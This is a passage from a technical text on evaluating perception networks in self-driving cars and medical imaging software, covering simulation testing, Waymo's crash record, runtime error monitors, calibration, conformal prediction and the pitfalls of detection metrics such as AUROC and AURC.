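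*TeraSim* (2025) simulates continuous, realistic traffic to address this problem. In about 6,000 test runs, the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed once every 240 miles, over 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The result is useful for a planner this weak, but one as good as the human benchmark would crash about once in 540,000 miles, and the estimate would then depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduces very rare behaviour.

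TeraSim also gave the planner the true position of every object, so the test could not reveal perception errors or how the planner responds to them. Such a test would have missed a problem in the Tempe crash, because with perfect perception the woman's label would not have changed and the rule that discarded her earlier positions would not have applied.

Developers can also let an algorithm search for failures. It runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a collision, and changes the pedestrian's speed, the starting time or the lighting to bring the next run closer. This finds failures far faster than random testing. To estimate a real failure rate from the results, engineers must correct for how much more often the search produced these conditions than real traffic does. Suppose the search makes a certain kind of crossing 1,000 times more common than it really is, and the car fails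 in 20 of 10,000 runs. Those failures then add 2 per million encounters to the real failure rate. But the algorithm varies only the conditions its designers chose, and it may keep finding one kind of failure while missing another, so a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the car is safe.

A third approach looks for subgroups on which a model fails systematically. The simplest way is to split labelled test data by known attributes. Herd and colleagues split theirs by weather and time of day. Besides the failures in fog, they found that their detector recognised only 218 of 375 people (58%) on rainy nights, against 65% on clear days. If nobody has recorded the relevant attribute, an algorithm can group images that a neural network represents similarly and flag the groups with many errors. A person then has to work out what the images in each group have in common. This might reveal,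 for example, that software for detecting collapsed lungs mostly recognises the tube that doctors insert to treat them, and so misses the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives an example from a different task. A language model read crash reports written by operators of automated vehicles and recorded details such as which vehicle struck the other. It identified the striking vehicle correctly in 86.7% of the 1,604 crashes that could be checked against other data. But in a set of 26 crashes in which the automated car struck the other vehicle, it agreed with the data on only 7. The model tended to adopt the operators' framing.

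Searching for subgroups requires correct labels and enough cases in each group, and it can produce false discoveries. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, and if developers test each at the usual 5% level, about 50 will look worse than average by chance. Developers need new data to confirm which differences are real, and the rarest groups, such as trucks in fog at night, of which Herd and colleagues had only one, are too small to confirm.

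Labels are often missing, for instance when a hospital wants to know whether a device will work on its own patients. Some methods estimate accuracy without them. One starts from labelled data on which the model is, say, 90% accurate and finds the confidence score that 90% of its outputs exceed. If only 82% of outputs at the hospital exceed that score, the estimated accuracy there is 82%. This can reveal a broad decline early and with little effort. It fails when the model gives wrong outputs high confidence scores, because the estimate then stays high while the accuracy falls.

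Another method compares two separately trained models. If they give different answers to a yes-or-no question on 6% of scans, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 3%. It may be much higher, since the comparison cannot reveal errors that both models make.

Every method of this kind depends on assumptions, because the same set of scans could come from a hospital where the model is right or from one where a different disease produces the same images. These methods also estimate averages, so they are of little use for an error that occurs once in 100,000 cases.

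When labels are missing, developers can sometimes test a model by changing an input in a way whose correct effect on the output they know. For example, a network that detects a pedestrian in a picture should still do so after light fog is added. Jang used this method to test the language model's ratings of whether a reasonable person would have reported a crash to the police, making 12 kinds of edit to 50 reports. Adding a reason to call the police, such as an injury, raised the rating in 94 to 100% of cases. Edits that should have made no difference, such as renaming the operator, left it unchanged in only 82%. These tests detect inconsistency, so a network that misses people in wheelchairs both with and without fog would pass.

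### A fleet with fewer crashes than human drivers

All these methods help developers find and repair errors, but none can establish how many remain. This leads to a serious objection to the argument from detection. If a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles and injured far fewer people than human drivers would have, proof that it detects each error seems unnecessary. The crash record directly measures the combined effect of perception errors, late alarms and bad responses, without separate estimates of each term in the formula. Waiting for better proof could also do harm if people keep dying in crashes that the automated cars would have avoided.

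Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the strongest record of this kind. By June 2026, its published comparison with human drivers' crash rates covered 271.3 million driverless miles. Waymo takes the human rates from local police records for the same types of road and weights them towards the areas where its cars drive most. The comparison excludes freeways. The latest peer-reviewed version, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles.

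The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read every crash report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Without this step, the comparison with human drivers would be unfair to Waymo, because companies must report even trivial contact and human drivers often don't.

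| Source and outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60 to 75%) |
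| Teoh and colleagues: injury crash | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68 to 89%) |

The intervals for Waymo's own comparison follow from its crash counts if the human rate is treated as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. The figure for serious injuries is based on 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The reductions are much too large to be due to chance, and an independent group found a similar result for injury crashes using a different method.

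The size of the reduction still depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to dense, risky streets and adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and make no adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo's latest rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below the first figure and still 47% below the second. The second comparison is biased against Waymo, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that people would not normally report.

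Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than people does not make a fleet "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard, but Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

Crashes involving driverless cars injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. In Jang's data, about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody on board. About 28% of crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. Occupancy affects how severe a crash is, but it cannot explain why Waymo's cars have fewer crashes, or why they injured pedestrians in 7 crashes when Waymo's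 benchmark predicts 93.

Waymo's record is still too short to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Based on figures from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers in the same areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have about a one in three chance of having none over that distance. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six, and a fleet with the same rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

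The mileage also combines many software versions. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and drove about 170 million more by the following June. At that pace, Waymo would need to run one version for about a year and a half to collect 275 million miles on it. Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and uses the crash record afterwards to check its safety process.

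An average can also hide a type of scene that the cars handle badly. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came to a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an inquiry by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. Nobody was hurt, so the incident did not affect the injury figures. NHTSA learned of it from a media report, after the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles.

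## How runtime monitors recognise a probable error

A runtime monitor has no right answer to compare the network's output with, so it has to rely on indirect signs of error. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four sources of these signs: a second sensor, knowledge of what is physically possible, consistency over time, and how the network arrived at its output. A monitor can also check the input before the network uses it.

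Two errors will show what each kind of monitor can notice. A woman in a long dark coat is standing at the kerb on a clear day, and a car's perception network labels her "post". The other error is the stroke software's score of 0.41 for a patient with a blocked artery, which is below the threshold of 0.5. (The figures in the worked examples are invented.)

### Signs in the input

The simplest monitors check image properties such as brightness. Dario and colleagues used one that fits a curve to each property's values in the training images and rejects images whose values fall at the extreme ends. Other monitors learn what a usable image looks like. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for farm machinery. It sorted 1,592 clear, dirty, foggy, rain-spotted and overexposed images into safe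 and unsafe with 97.6 to 98.9% accuracy. This result does not show how well the monitor would recognise a missed obstacle in a good image.

Neither of the two errors would trigger such a monitor, because both images are sharp and well exposed. Ferreira and colleagues find that these checks work well for sensor defects, lighting and weather, but miss subtler changes such as a new kind of object. An autoencoder like the one in SMIRK is more likely to detect those. But two networks trained on the same images can learn different features, so an autoencoder may reconstruct the woman in the coat accurately even when the perception network makes an error on the same image.

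In medicine, an input monitor can catch the wrong kind of image before the software scores it. In *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists its own research projects on detecting unfamiliar inputs, tracking drift and evaluating models across several hospitals. In one FDA study, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) found that simple image statistics could not even separate chest X-rays from other medical images, so they used the internal values of a neural network to measure how unusual an image is.

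### Signs inside the network

A network turns an image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features. Its last layer combines the features into one raw score, called a logit, for each label. Many monitors compare the features of a new image with those of the training images.

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the features normally vary together:

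D = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of features of the new image, μ is their average over the training images, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair rises and falls together. Suppose a monitor for the stroke software uses two features, each scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. For two such features a and b with correlation r, the formula becomes

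D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

A scan with the values 1.5 and 1.5 has a distance of about 1.5, while a scan with 1.5 and −1.5 has a distance of 6.7, although each value on its own is just as ordinary. The two features rise together in nearly all training scans, so a scan in which one is high and the other is low is very unusual.

Zamzmi and colleagues tested this distance and a simpler measure, the angle between two lists of features. Their method raised an alarm when an image's value was more than three standard deviations from the average for the training images. It caught 98.0% of head or body scans taken in the wrong plane, 98.4% of X-rays that did not show a chest, and 85.4% of children's chest X-rays in a test with adult ones. The last task, in which it missed about one in seven, is the hardest and the most realistic, since a hospital could easily send a child's X-ray to software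 meant for adults.

A basic weakness of distance in feature space is that a network learns only the features that help it tell its own labels apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance was larger for a random dog image than for a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

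Li and colleagues found that, in larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised this figure by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and the best choice for one kind worsened detection of others. Developers who do not know what a vehicle will encounter on the road cannot make that choice in advance.

Other monitors record which neurons are active. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that writes each neuron in a layer as 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not, and stores every pattern that occurred in the training data. Suppose the stored patterns are 1011 and 1001, and the image of the woman in the coat produces 0110, which differs from the first in three places and from the second in four. A monitor that allows only one difference would raise an alarm.

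A related monitor stores the range of values each neuron takes during training and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) improved one such monitor by computing the ranges without the training images that the network got wrong, since these widen the ranges. The monitor then caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, with hardly any more false alarms.

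A monitor can also use the network's internal values to detect that the network has missed an object. This is useful because a missed object has no label or confidence score to check. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), a survey of such monitors, describes one that looks for missed objects in lidar data. It worked better with the network's early layers than with the last one, perhaps because the early layers still contained traces of the object.

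*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features that the model's output depends on, such as those for runway markings, are present. Developers identify these features beforehand. If they are absent for a new image, the system discards the output, even if the image looks normal and the output has high confidence. European aviation guidance already lists the model's internal representation of the situation as something to monitor, alongside the input and the output.

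### Signs in the output

A network that chooses between labels usually converts its logits into numbers that add up to 1, with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for label i. Suppose the logits for the woman in the coat are 2.0 for pedestrian, 0.5 for cyclist and 3.0 for post. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 20.09, which add up to 29.12, so the softmax values are 0.25, 0.06 and 0.69. The largest, 0.69, is the maximum softmax probability, which serves as the network's confidence. A monitor that requires at least 0.8 would raise an alarm.

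The stroke software has only two possible answers. Its score of 0.41 for a blockage means 0.59 for no blockage, so its confidence is 0.59 and the same monitor would flag the scan. For software with two answers, a confidence monitor simply flags scores within a range around the threshold, in this case between 0.2 and 0.8.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If all three logits for the woman were 5 higher, the confidence would still be 0.69. The energy score keeps the information that softmax loses:

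E = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The energy is −ln 29.12 = −3.37 for the original logits and −8.37 for the higher ones. Familiar images tend to produce large logits and therefore low energies. If ordinary posts have energies around −8, a monitor could flag the woman because −3.37 is too high.

The energy score is not always better. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several such scores in which the plain maximum softmax probability did best overall, though no score was best on every dataset.

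### Why a network can be confidently wrong

Softmax always distributes a total of 1 among the labels the network knows, with no label for "none of these". Li and colleagues give the example of a network that only distinguishes cats from dogs. It may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has features that distinguish dogs from cats.

Confidence can even grow as inputs become less like the training data. In many networks, once an input is far enough from that data, the logits grow in proportion to its distance. If the difference between two logits is 2, the confidence is 0.88. If an input three times as far away produces a difference of 6, the confidence is 0.998. Cheng and colleagues showed the effect by giving 10,000 pictures of clothes to a network that classifies handwritten digits. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence of at least 0.95.

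A network's confidence is useful only to the extent that it matches how often the network is right. A network is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of its outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. To measure this, developers group outputs by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that was correct. Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% are correct, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 68% are correct. The gaps are 5 and 2 percentage points, and their average, weighted by group size, is 3.8 points. This average is called the expected calibration error.

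A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T before softmax. With T = 3, the network's confidence that the woman is a post falls from 0.69 to 0.46. The order of the labels stays the same, so the network makes the same errors with less confidence. In the digit experiment, T = 3 and a minimum confidence of 0.6 rejected a large share of the clothing images while keeping the network's performance on digits. When software chooses between two answers, the same scans still have the lowest confidence after temperature scaling, so the method corrects the confidence values but doesn't make errors easier to pick out.

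Good calibration also doesn't ensure that a monitor can find errors. If 5% of a hospital's scans show a blocked artery and the software gives every scan a score of 0.05, its scores are perfectly calibrated. Yet it misses every blockage with the same 0.95 confidence it has in its correct results, so a monitor can't use that confidence to tell them apart. Software that is well calibrated on one set of patients may also be poorly calibrated on another.

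### Plausibility and consistency over time

Some outputs are suspicious because they contradict ordinary knowledge. A pedestrian cannot be four metres tall, and one who moves five metres in the tenth of a second between frames would be travelling at 180 km/h. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that check the size and position of bounding boxes, or flag objects that keep appearing and disappearing in a video.

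A check of this kind might have helped in Tempe. A rule that raises an alarm after two label changes within two seconds would have triggered 4.2 seconds before impact, about two seconds before the car was too close to stop. Whether such a rule is practical depends on how often the labels of harmless objects also change this quickly.

The car keeps moving while a monitor waits for more frames. At 10 frames per second, a monitor that needs three suspicious frames takes 0.3 seconds, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time. Consistency checks also cannot detect stable errors, such as a network labelling a woman "post" in every frame, because the labels never change.

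A monitor can check a single scan, which has no next frame for comparison, by making small changes to it and running the software again. If rotating the scan by two degrees raises the score from 0.41 to 0.66, the original result is doubtful. Researchers have mostly used this method to find images that an attacker has manipulated. It requires several runs per image, which is more practical in a hospital than in a moving car.

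### Disagreement between models and sensors

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. The usual measure of their disagreement is the variance of their outputs:

variance = (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²

M is the number of networks, pₘ is the output of network m, and p̄ is their average output. Suppose five networks give the patient's scan scores of 0.85, 0.10, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.45. The average is 0.41 and the variance is 0.091, a standard deviation of 0.30. For another scan, the scores are 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43, which have the same average but a variance of only 0.0002. All five networks score the second scan as ambiguous, whereas the first scan's score depends mostly on which network is used. A single network's score of 0.41 would not distinguish these two cases.

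The variance, like a comparison of two models, cannot reveal errors that all the networks make. Ferreira and colleagues say an ensemble's members should be accurate, independent and numerous enough, which is hard to achieve when the networks share training data. Ensembles also multiply the computing time. A less demanding variant, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network several times with some of its neurons randomly switched off. Hodge and colleagues consider both methods good enough for testing before release and for less critical systems, but not for most safety-critical monitoring in operation.

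Using a different sensor makes a check more independent. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that compares a camera network's map of the scene with lidar points, and another that uses a second camera to find objects missed in the first camera's images. These methods can check whether an object is there and how far away it is, but they help much less with identifying it. For example, lidar would confirm that something narrow and upright is standing at the kerb, which could be either a post or a woman in a long coat. The stroke software has no second sensor unless the hospital does another kind of scan.

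### Conformal prediction

Thresholds such as 0.8 for confidence are arbitrary unless something connects them to an error rate. Conformal prediction makes this connection by giving a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Its usual form has four steps:

1. Developers set aside n calibration examples with known answers that the network did not use in training.
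2. For each example they calculate a score for how badly the network did, usually 1 minus the softmax value of the correct label.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the cut-off q.
4. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose softmax value is at least 1 − q.

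Suppose n is 99 and α is 0.1. Then k is 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the prediction set contains every label with a softmax value of at least 0.25. For the woman in the coat, the set is {post, pedestrian}, because the unrounded value for pedestrian is 0.254. The network's top answer is still wrong, but the planner now has a warning that the object may be a person. With the same cut-off, the set for the scan with a score of 0.41 contains both possible answers, which is a reason to send the scan to a radiologist.

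The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 90%. This is because, if the new case is of the same kind as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, and so has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds however bad the network is, although a bad network will produce large and useless sets.

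This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Driving violates this assumption because calibration images from summer do not represent a foggy evening in November, and successive frames show the same scene. Suppose a car meets 1,000 pedestrians and sees each in 30 frames. A 10% error rate could mean three bad frames per pedestrian, which a tracker can bridge, or it could mean that the sets leave out 100 of the pedestrians in all 30 frames. At a new hospital, a different scanner or different patients can also shift a medical device's scores, so the developers would have to recalibrate it with labelled scans from that hospital.

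Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is only an average over all cases. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of adults and 45% of children, and a tenth of the patients are children, the overall figure is still 90%. If 5% of scans show a blocked artery, the sets could leave out the right answer for all of those patients and still reach 90% overall. Developers can prevent this by calibrating separately on patients with blocked arteries, if they have data from enough of these patients.

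The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with a single answer, which are the ones a system would act on. Suppose 600 of 1,000 scans get both possible answers and 400 get only one, and 100 of those single answers are wrong. The sets contain the right answer for the guaranteed 90% of scans, but a quarter of the single answers are wrong.

Very low error rates require many calibration examples. For α = 0.0001, the developers need at least 9,999, because with fewer the position k is beyond the end of the list and every set has to contain all labels. All of these examples must also be exchangeable with the car's next frame.

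### Selective prediction

A system that withholds doubtful outputs makes fewer errors on the rest. This is called selective prediction, and the risk–coverage curve shows how much it gains. Developers sort test cases by confidence, accept only the most confident ones and count the errors among them. ("Coverage" here has Henriksson's meaning, the share of outputs accepted.) For 1,000 scans, the curve might look like this:

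| Scans accepted | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 700 | 12 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.0% |

Rejecting the 100 scans with the lowest confidence removes 30 errors, half of the total, along with 70 correct results. Rejecting the next 200 removes only 18 more errors, along with 182 correct results. The error rate stops falling once fewer than 500 scans are accepted, because the remaining errors have the same confidence as the correct outputs. No confidence threshold will remove these errors, so the developers need another kind of signal to detect them.

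Developers can add the reject option to a finished network or train both together. Ferreira and colleagues note that joint training can improve performance on a specific task, but every change to the monitor then requires retraining the whole model. They prefer separate development, partly because a different team is less likely to repeat the first team's mistakes.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and hazardous

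All these signals are evidence of something, but not always of the same thing. An input can be unfamiliar, an output can be wrong, and a wrong output can be hazardous, and these come apart in practice:

| Case | Car | Stroke software |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input, correct output | Person in a carnival costume, labelled pedestrian | Scan from a new scanner, scored correctly |
| Familiar input, wrong but harmless output | Tree labelled as a street lamp | Low score for a stroke patient whose scan a radiologist is already reading |
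| Familiar input, wrong and hazardous output | Woman in a dark coat labelled "post" as she steps into the road | Score of 0.41 for a stroke patient when nobody is looking |

Research has concentrated on unfamiliar inputs. Of the 16 monitors that Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate, ten detect unfamiliar inputs of some kind, and only one targets missed objects. They conclude that no single monitor can handle all the risks.

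Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge runtime monitors by the errors they catch, not by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. One reason is that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. When the researchers brightened a set of test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the images look different from the training data, but a monitor that rejected them all would discard mostly correct outputs.

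They then used known labels to simulate a monitor that recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly, and tested it with two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed objects that the network had no label for, the monitor still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. The missed errors were on familiar images. With blurred, brightened or manipulated images, the monitor missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

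The 7% figure probably greatly overstates how well such monitors work, because these tests contain a large share of unfamiliar images. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images, as this one was before the brightening, and on every image of an unknown object. If half of the images show unknown objects, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 94% of the errors. If only one image in 1,000 shows an unknown object, it catches less than 2%, because nearly all the errors are on familiar images.

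Hodge and colleagues see more use for detecting unfamiliar inputs, although they too warn against treating "unfamiliar" as "unsafe". They describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Its network may become very uncertain under a black ceiling, though the colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions. They still see uses for detecting unfamiliar inputs throughout a system's life. Before training, it can show what is missing from the data. During testing, it can reveal conditions that the network has not learned well, and after release, it can show that the roads or patients are changing.

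An unfamiliar input matters even when the output is correct, because the evidence in the assurance case may not apply to it. If a hospital installs a new scanner and the stroke software happens to score its first 50 scans correctly, that evidence still comes from other scanners. Guérin and colleagues are right about the alarm that has to stop a bad output from reaching the brakes or the worklist, and the residual-rate formula requires the share of errors caught. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate check on whether the evidence still applies.

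Neither target accounts for hazard. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using the hazard analysis of the whole system to work out when an error is dangerous, and cite a study in which obstacle-detection errors mattered only at certain speeds and distances. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. If the network labels the woman "post" when she is 60 metres away, it has more than three seconds to correct the label before the car must brake. At 15 metres it has less than a tenth of a second. The confidence may be 0.69 in both cases, so a monitor that uses only the confidence cannot distinguish the two errors. It also needs the car's speed, its planned path and the distance to the woman. A monitor for the stroke software would need an estimate of how long the patient's scan will wait to be read, which cannot be measured from the image.

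## Why a high detector score may not mean useful detection

Researchers usually summarize a monitor's performance as a single score between 0 and 1, and scores above 0.9 are common. A monitor with such a score can still raise fifty false alarms for every correct one, or raise the correct ones too late for a car to brake.

### What the usual scores measure

Each threshold on a monitor's score gives one detection rate and one false alarm rate, and AUROC summarises these rates across all thresholds. It is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

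AUROC gives a false alarm rate of 60% as much weight as one of 1%, although nobody would run a car with a monitor that flagged 60% of correct outputs. Suppose monitor A scores half of the errors above every correct output and can't tell the other half from correct outputs. Monitor B scores every error just below the most suspicious quarter of the correct outputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. Monitor A can catch half of the errors without any false alarms, but monitor B catches nothing until it also flags a quarter of the correct outputs.

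Many researchers also report the false alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of correct outputs the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of errors. This describes a real operating point, but not necessarily one that a car or hospital could tolerate, and it doesn't account for how rare errors are. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on how common errors are, so a figure from a test with many errors does not apply to driving where errors are rare.

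The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages the error rate among accepted outputs over all thresholds. For n outputs, sorted from most to least confident,

AURC = (1/n) Σₖ (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ rᵢ

where rᵢ is 1 if output i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Lower is better. Unlike AUROC, this measure also reflects how accurate the model is. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give an example in which this changes the verdict. On a set of small photographs, a separate network that predicts whether the model is right had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of the model. But the averaging also made the model itself more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%), and its AURC was better, at 0.067 against 0.073.

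*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC is also distorted, because it gives too much weight to the most confident errors. In a test with 1,000 outputs, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in 500th place, mainly because of thresholds that accept only a few outputs. Traub and colleagues divide the number of accepted errors by the total number of outputs instead of the number accepted. This reduces the factor to about 2, and the result is the average risk of an undetected error. The change substantially altered the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six data sets, so the choice of measure can determine which monitor ranks first.

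### One error in a thousand outputs

Suppose that a model makes 1 error in 1,000 outputs, and that its monitor detects 95% of errors with a false alarm rate of 5%. If the scores of errors and of correct outputs both follow bell curves of the same width, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.99. For 100,000 outputs, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 errors | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 correct outputs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

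Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or 1.9%. In general, if π is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If the detection rate stayed the same, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be real.

Whether a precision of 1.9% is acceptable depends on the response to an alarm. There are about 53 false alarms for each real one, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if acting on a real one does more than 53 times as much good as acting on a false one does harm. A second look at a scan might well meet this condition, but hard braking on a motorway probably would not.

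At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. Developers can reduce the number by smoothing over time, for example by requiring three suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, which leaves four or five false alarms an hour. The rule delays each real alarm by two frames, or 0.2 seconds. Requiring ten frames in a row would delay it by 0.9 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 18 metres.

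Successive frames are not independent, however. If low sun makes one frame look suspicious, it will usually do the same to the next. Suppose the 1,800 flagged frames come in 60 bursts of 30 frames each. Every burst is long enough to satisfy the three-frame rule, so the detector still raises 60 false alarms an hour. Developers have to use continuous recordings to measure the effect of smoothing, because they cannot calculate it from the false-alarm rate per frame.

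### Foreign images and familiar errors

Researchers often test a monitor by training a network on one collection of images and then mixing images from another into the test data. For instance, a network trained to read house numbers might be shown photographs of animals and vehicles. Half of the 16 monitors that Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate have results on handwritten digits or a standard set of tiny photographs. Errors in operation often come from much smaller differences. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer images that then has to detect people in winter clothes.

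Jaeger and colleagues tested whether results on foreign images carry over to such cases. They compared 13 confidence scores on six image collections, including tissue samples and animal photos from automatic cameras. The tests covered familiar images, images corrupted in 15 ways at five strengths, new varieties of known objects, and new objects. No published method beat the plain maximum softmax probability across this range.

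The Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the softmax baseline when a network for house numbers received ordinary photographs, with an AURC of 0.049 against 0.053 (lower is better). On familiar animal photographs it did much worse, with 0.188 against 0.086. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that none of the advanced scores it compared consistently beat the softmax baseline on medical images.

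Jaeger and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons may have unintentionally understated the baseline's performance. At the usual numerical precision, computers round many high confidence scores to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. On one set of photographs, this rounding alone lowered the baseline's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86.

Benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar objects in street scenes and similar images have further faults. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found people in a common benchmark's images that were supposed to contain only unfamiliar objects, although the networks had learned to recognise people. In one part of the benchmark, the network detected nothing in up to 59% of the images. Ignoring an object is the most dangerous kind of error for a car, but AUROC and the false alarm rate at 95% detection cannot measure it because there is no output to score.

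### Telling hospitals apart

A detector can also score well by recognising where an image came from. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, tested this with software that outlines the prostate in MRI scans. The software was trained on one hospital's scans and then run on 86 scans from five others. The average overlap between its outlines and the experts' ranged from 18% at the worst hospital to 89% at the best. A detector that only distinguishes these two hospitals will score well when researchers rank all scans together, but it can't help a clinician at either hospital find which outlines to correct.

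Joham and colleagues therefore ranked the scans both together and separately for each hospital. They measured how far each detector's AURC was from that of a perfect detector, so lower values are better:

| Detector for prostate scans | All hospitals together | Average within each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the whole image with the training images | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Compares the outline's shape with correct outlines | 1.4 | 2.8 |
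| Compares the image with the outline drawn on it | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The shape detector is clearly better than the one that uses the image with its outline in the combined ranking, but the test could not distinguish them within hospitals. The combined ranking is still useful because a reviewer with scans from several hospitals would want to start with the worst hospital.

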